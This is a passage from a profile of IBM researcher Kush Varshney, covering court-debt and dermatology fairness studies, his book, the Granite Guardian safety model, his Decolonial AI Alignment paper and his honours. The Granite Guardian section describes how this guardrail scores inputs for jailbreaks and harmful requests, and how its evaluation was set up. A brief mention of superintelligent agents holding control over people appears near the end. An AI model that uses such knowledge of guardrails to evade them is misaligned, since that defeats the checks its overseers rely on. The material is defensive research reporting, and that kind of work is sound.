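| Marijuana possession, 2nd degree | 443 | Young or middle-aged Black people in areas with few college graduates | $716 | 60% more likely |
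| Writing a bad cheque | 800 | Middle-aged men in affluent, educated, majority-white areas | $803 | 4.67 times as likely |

The figure of 9.8 is a ratio of odds, and the ratio of probabilities implied by the same data is lower, about 8. The men in question made up 41% of people with the charge and 85% of those above the threshold. These percentages imply that no more than about two dozen people were above it. The search also chose the group and the threshold because they made the contrast large, so a new set of cases would probably show a smaller one. None of the seven features records earlier convictions, although in Alabama a second charge of possession for personal use is always a felony, which carries higher penalties.

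Across the charges, however, the search consistently picked out Black subgroups as having unusually high debts. Fines and Fees Justice Center's *Findings from the Jefferson County Equitable Fines and Fees Project* summarises a later study that supports this general pattern. Using court data from 2018 to 2022, the study found that Black people owed $356 more on average than white people. The summary also reports that bad-cheque cases fall disproportionately on Black women, who often wrote the cheques for groceries. This is compatible with the surprising result about affluent men, because they were only 5% of people with the charge and probably wrote larger cheques.

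Varshney told Humans of AI in December 2023 that the analysis had led to further work with the judges, who were starting a pilot in which defendants would owe a flat $100 and be done if they paid at once. According to the 2024 paper, which does not mention this scheme, the judges saw the results in 2022 and the court was expected to develop and test remedies over the next few years.

Some evidence supports the idea behind a flat charge. According to PARCA's *Lower Fines and Fees Raise MORE Revenue than Higher Fines and Fees* (2025), the quarter of people with the smallest court debts, typically $121, tended to pay them off. Debts in the top quarter, typically $1,827 at the start, nearly doubled over five years. But the courts had imposed higher amounts on poor people than on better-off ones, so part of the difference must come from ability to pay. Only a pilot that lowers the amount for similar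 people could separate the effect of the amount from the effect of ability to pay.

### Skin tone in dermatology

In the summer of 2019 Varshney also mentored Newton Kinyanjui and Timothy Odonga, master's students at Carnegie Mellon University Africa. They asked whether software that diagnoses skin disease works equally well on light and dark skin. *Fairness of Classifiers Across Skin Tones in Dermatology* (2020), by Kinyanjui, Odonga and colleagues including Varshney, examined two public image collections, one of lesions for detecting skin cancer and one of many different skin diseases. Neither came with skin-tone labels, so the team trained models to mask out the diseased area and calculated the tone of the remaining skin as an angle,

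arctan((L − 50)/b),

where L is lightness and b is how yellow the colour is. Skin with L = 70 and b = 15 has an angle of 53°, which is light. With L = 40 and the same b, the angle is −34°, which is dark.

Most images fell between 34.5° and 48°, at the lighter end. The team found no measurable relationship between skin tone and the classifiers' accuracy, but the collections had too few images of dark skin to show much about how the classifiers perform on it.

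The work then moved from machine-learning training data to medical textbooks. In 2023, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, Celia Cintas, Varshney and colleagues published STAR-ED, a system that extracts the pictures from a textbook file, keeps those that show skin and classifies the skin as lighter or darker. In four commonly used medical textbooks, only 10.5% of the skin images showed brown or black skin. People had previously counted such pictures by hand, and automation lets a publisher check a book before printing it. The study did not test whether the books' readers misdiagnose dark-skinned patients more often.

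### A book without a publisher

Varshney said his months in Nairobi gave him the space to decide, once he was back, to write his book *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. He had finished two-thirds of the manuscript when the publisher cancelled the contract. He told the IEEE Signal Processing Society that he had learned from the failure and could now reach a broader audience by publishing the book himself, which he did in February 2022.

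After an introduction, the book has parts on data, basic modelling, reliability, interaction with people, and purpose. It teaches detection theory before machine learning, much as he had learned them. The part on reliability covers fairness alongside changes in the data and deliberate attacks. The last part has chapters on lived experience and social good.

One of its main messages, he told Humans of AI, is not to take shortcuts. He means that every stage of a project, from stating the problem to evaluating the model, needs its own checks, and that a single review at the end cannot replace them.

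Asked in 2023 what he would change, Varshney said he would alter little but add material on foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. A traditional project starts with a problem and then collects data, whereas a foundation model starts with a mass of data and gets its specific purpose later. Nobody can test it fully for every use, so evaluation becomes more like an audit for unwanted behaviour. He would also cover new risks, including false statements, missing sources, and bullying or "gaslighting" in conversation. He would add the tension between safety and creativity too, which he and his brother Lav had written about that March.

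## What has he worked on since language models arrived, and which honours has he received?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Varshney's group had already done some work on making large language models trustworthy. ChatGPT's popularity forced the group to "go all in", he told Humans of AI a year later. The student projects on his CV fit this account. In summer 2022, two of the nine had large language models in their titles. In summer 2023, all six were about language models or other generative AI, with topics such as tracing the sources of a model's answer, probing models for weaknesses and keeping them away from taboo subjects.

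Much of this work comes under AI governance, the checks, records and controls that an organisation applies to an AI system from design to use. In the same interview, Varshney described it as making sure that every check happens and that a failed one triggers a warning or stops the process. IBM sells governance software called watsonx.governance. According to an IBM profile (2024) celebrating Varshney's appointment as an IBM Fellow, his work on the open-source toolkits for fairness, explanation and uncertainty, the algorithms for reducing bias, and FactSheets has helped clients who use the software. The profile does not give figures for clients or results, or list the methods the product contains.

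### Granite Guardian

A guardian model is a separate model that checks a language model's inputs and outputs for specified risks. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) introduced IBM's version, which anyone can download. Varshney is one of the paper's 23 authors and one of its four corresponding authors. The paper appeared in 2025 at NAACL, a language-technology conference.

Granite Guardian checks users' messages and models' answers for harmful content, including social bias, profanity, violence, sexual content and unethical behaviour. It also checks for jailbreaks, which are messages written to trick a model into ignoring its rules. For systems that look up documents and answer from them, it checks whether the documents are relevant to the question, whether the answer is supported by the documents, and whether it addresses what the user asked. In one example from the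 paper, a document says that an Andy Warhol film was first shown in July 1964, and also mentions the birth date of the man who showed it. An answer that gives the birth date as the date of the showing fails the second check, even though that date appears in the document.

IBM trained two sizes of the model, with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, starting from its own Granite 3.0 language models. Three annotators separately labelled each of about 10,000 exchanges. For the first 7,000, the team paired questions from a public Anthropic dataset with answers from three language models. The team trained an early version on these labels and used it to choose 1,000 more exchanges, mostly ones it rated almost equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Language models wrote the rest, along with much other training material. That other material included harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how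 to smash a ball in tennis, and harmful requests disguised using 24 techniques.

To check a message, the software gives the guardian the text and a definition of the risk in plain English, and asks whether the risk is present. The answer must be "Yes" or "No", and the probabilities of the two words give a score:

P(risk) = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)).

Here p(Yes) is the total probability of the variants of the word, such as "yes" and "YES", among the 20 most likely first words, and p(No) is the same total for "No". If they are 0.6 and 0.3, the score is 0.67. Whoever runs the system decides how high a score must be to block a message. That choice involves the same trade-off between misses and false alarms that Varshney studied in his doctorate.

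Padhi and colleagues combined several public benchmarks and compared the guardian with models from Meta and Google. These are some of the results:

| Model | AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0, 8 billion | 0.871 | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0, 2 billion | 0.782 | 0.747 | 0.614 |
| Llama Guard 2, 8 billion (Meta) | 0.841 | 0.627 | 0.852 |
| ShieldGemma, 27 billion (Google) | 0.772 | 0.295 | 0.849 |

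AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the model catches, and precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful.

The larger Granite Guardian has the best AUC of the nine models compared, but parts of the set-up favoured it. The team ran ShieldGemma with only its "dangerous content" policy, although the benchmarks also count hate speech and sexual material as harmful. This probably explains some of ShieldGemma's low recall. Three of the benchmarks also take at least some of their questions from the Anthropic dataset that supplied Granite Guardian's training examples. Granite Guardian has the best combined score for recall and precision on all three, but three versions of Llama Guard score higher than it on a benchmark from OpenAI. The shared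 questions can't fully explain Granite Guardian's results, because it also has the best combined score on ToxicChat, a set of messages from real users.

Benchmarks also contain a much higher share of harmful text than most chatbots are likely to receive. When the threshold is set to flag about 10% of harmless texts, the larger model catches 68% of harmful ones. If 100 of 10,000 messages were harmful, the model would catch 68 of them but also flag 990 harmless messages, so about 94% of its flags would be wrong. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more harmful messages.

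The larger model has an average AUC of 0.854 over nine benchmarks that test whether answers stick to their source documents, second to a specialised model's 0.873. The paper also reports that the guardian caught every jailbreak in ToxicChat. A model that flagged every message would also catch them all, so the result means little without the number of false alarms.

These scores are for version 3.0, from December 2024. IBM's Granite language models have since reached version 4.2, according to *IBM lance Granite 4.2, les tout derniers grands modèles de langage*, and a 2024 ranking is a poor guide to how guardian models compare now. Varshney and nine of his coauthors on the guardian also wrote "Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails" for a workshop in July 2026.

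The guardian works in English, and the 18 annotators whose details the paper lists all lived in the United States. A year earlier, Varshney had argued that judgements about right and wrong should come from the communities that use a model.

### Whose values should a model follow?

In *Decolonial AI Alignment*, Varshney (2023) made that argument about alignment, which means making a model follow intended values, rules or instructions. The AIES conference on AI, ethics and society published it in 2024. Coloniality is the domination that outlasts formal colonial rule, including power over what counts as knowledge. Varshney compares the companies behind closed models, which customers can use only through the company's service, to metropoles, the ruling centres of empires.

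The first of his three complaints is that customers lack the access needed to retrain a closed model to follow different values. He considers the customisation that OpenAI offered in 2023 superficial.

Second, Varshney argues that companies treat their own morality as universal. He asks to whom a model is "helpful" or "harmless", terms that sound beyond dispute. Workers paid to rate a model's answers have to apply the company's values or risk losing pay. Anthropic's written "constitution" for its model Claude draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Varshney thinks can also be criticised for coloniality.

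The third is that alignment methods take values only as explicit instructions, while many traditions pass them on through stories, sculpture or dance.

His alternative comes from Hindu moral philosophy, where *dharma* means right conduct. It includes both general duties (*sādhāraṇa-dharma*), such as telling the truth and not harming living beings, and duties particular to a person's situation (*viśeṣa-dharma*). A soldier who believes in not harming others may still kill on the battlefield, and a doctor who believes in truthfulness may lie to spare a patient a shock.

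Varshney told Humans of AI that IBM's clients make the same distinction. They all want to avoid false statements, hate speech and leaks of private information. But a grocery chain also wanted its chatbot never to mention poisonous foods, and a bank wanted its chatbot never to mention other banks. The grocer's rule would be harmful in a general-purpose model, which should be able to warn people about poisonous mushrooms.

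The bank's rule is a commercial preference, and a customer looking for the cheapest loan might want the opposite. The paper usually mentions application developers "and their communities" together, as if they wanted the same things. Its example from East Africa is more convincing. Jacaranda Health, which runs a digital maternal health service, further trained Meta's open model Llama 2 on Kiswahili text and on questions about health and farming. Jacaranda could not have done this with a closed model.

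Varshney sets four requirements. Developers must be free to retrain the model, the values should come from the communities that will use it, the method must accept values that aren't commands, and the process must be cheap enough for those communities.

To keep costs down he proposes low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original model alone and adds a small correction. If W is a table of the model's weights, the adapted model uses

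W + BA,

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, B and A with a width of 8 contain 65,536 numbers between them, compared with 16.8 million in W. A community could train such a correction for its own values and put it in a public library. A separate program would choose which corrections to apply in each situation, learning from feedback.

Much of this had not yet been built when he wrote. Researchers had tried the choosing program in earlier alignment work, but not with language models. Nobody had a reliable way to turn stories or dance into training data, and no benchmarks existed for harms particular to one community. *Alignment Studio*, a 2024 paper by Varshney and 18 colleagues, covers the technical side of aligning models to "particular contextual regulations".

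Varshney also wrote that filters on a model's output required few resources but could not be customised enough for his purpose. Granite Guardian partly addresses this by letting users write their own risk definitions, although Padhi and colleagues warn that these definitions need testing.

### When local control is repressive

Local control can also serve a repressive government. Varshney told Humans of AI that one such particular duty was a Chinese rule that generated content must uphold "core socialist values". He called this great for models deployed in China, though perhaps unnecessary elsewhere. He was speaking informally and may have meant only that a model has to obey local law. But a government that dictates what chatbots can say imposes its values on people who had no part in choosing them, and Varshney criticises the companies for doing the same.

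In the paper, Varshney responds to two related worries: that rejecting universal morality leaves a model with no sense of right and wrong, and that models with few controls are dangerous. On the second, he cites an argument by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues that open models add only negligible risk, and he goes further by calling such objections paternalistic. His response doesn't address the Chinese example. The argument about added risk was made about the models of 2023 and has no bearing on who gets to speak for a community.

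Other parts of the paper come closer to an answer. Varshney wants everyone, especially marginalised people, to take part in creating knowledge, and a government decree would not meet that standard. General duties could also limit particular ones, but the soldier's particular duty overrides a general one, and Varshney gives no rule for when that is allowed.

He is aware of the danger, and writes that Hindu nationalists have used decolonial arguments to justify vigilantism and laws against Muslims. He calls his own use of Hindu philosophy the antithesis of theirs. He also discusses critics who would set Hindu moral philosophy aside because of caste oppression and patriarchal texts, and sides with those who think the tradition can be separated from both. These replies defend his reading of Hinduism but don't provide a safeguard, because the system he proposes would work equally well with corrections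 from a nationalist or a health charity.

Varshney names several influences on the paper, including his upbringing as a Hindu in the United States, ancestors who worked for Indian independence, and his time in Africa. He also names IBM, which he says aims to help other companies do what they need to do. IBM belongs to the AI Alliance, which promotes open models, and Varshney discloses in the paper that he works for a member. His argument therefore suits his employer's business, which is a reason to examine it carefully but not to dismiss it. He also reports pressing IBM to add contract terms that stop its suppliers of human feedback from exploiting their workers.

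### Superintelligence and human agency

Varshney and four IBM colleagues continued the work on alignment in "Scopes of Alignment", a paper for a March 2025 workshop on AI governance. In January 2026 the same five applied for a patent on aligning models using rules about perceived harm and these "scopes".

"The Shepherd Test", which he wrote with Djallel Bouneffouf and Matthew Riemer, appeared at the AAAI conference in January 2026. It is about how superintelligent agents will balance care and control in what its subtitle calls "asymmetric relationships". A shepherd looks after the sheep but also decides what happens to them, and people might one day depend in a similar way on machines far more capable than themselves. The three applied for a patent on a "Shepherd Test Framework" the following month. The subject is a change for Varshney, who mentioned human extinction only briefly in *Decolonial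 AI Alignment* and called it a seemingly remote possibility.

His recent talks have been about human agency, people's capacity to decide and act for themselves. He gave "Human Agency in the Face of AI Agency" as a keynote at workshops in August and November 2025. He gave a later version, "Individual and Collective Human Agency in the Face of 'AI'", at the University of Washington in March 2026 and at Notre Dame in April. In January 2026 he spoke in Pune, India, on "Azadi in the age of AI" (*azadi* means freedom). He also returned to the idea of local control in an August 2025 talk in Kigali about enabling cooperatives to "decolonialize" AI.

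His CV lists a July 2026 paper on AI Steerability 360, a toolkit for steering the behaviour of language models. The toolkit's name follows the pattern of AI Fairness 360.

### Honours

The table gives Varshney's main honours. All come from outside IBM except the last.

| Year | Honour | Awarding body | Work recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Best Social Good Paper | KDD | Finding poor villages in satellite images |
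| 2020 | Tech Spotlight, runner-up | Belfer Center, Harvard Kennedy School | AI Fairness 360 |
| 2022 | Science and Innovation Management Breakthrough | Falling Walls Science Summit | AI Fairness 360 |
| 2022 | Innovation Award for AI for Good | VentureBeat, a technology news site | Project with the Urban Institute |
| 2023 | Industrial Innovation Award | IEEE Signal Processing Society | No project named on the CV |
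| 2024 | IEEE Fellow | IEEE, a society for electrical engineers | No project named on the CV |
| 2024 | IBM Fellow | IBM | Sustained technical achievement and leadership |

The awards from 2014 to 2022 recognise work by teams, while the two fellowships are personal.

IBM has named Fellows since 1963. By March 2026 it had named 341, of whom 74 were still active, according to IBM (2026). That is an average of about five a year. IBM named twelve in 2020, but only three in 2024, none in 2025 and two in 2026. Varshney's colleague Mojsilović became a Fellow in 2014. IBM made Varshney its Fellow for AI Governance, to work on reducing the harms of language models and governing them safely.

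IBM has given him many other internal awards, mostly for team projects. He was on the WellPoint team that won the company's Gerstner Award for Client Excellence in 2013. In 2021 he received Corporate Technical Awards for work on trustworthy AI and on employee analytics. IBM Research recognised Granite Guardian as an "Accomplishment" in 2025, and gave its contributions to watsonx.governance and open source the higher grade of "Outstanding Accomplishment".

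### Professional service

Varshney was a program chair of the AIES conference in 2024 and general chair in 2025. The conference published three of his papers in 2024, including *Decolonial AI Alignment*. Since 2023 he has been a director of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance and a member of the steering committee of FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. In 2018 and 2019 he belonged to a working group on safety-critical AI at the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies and civil-society groups.
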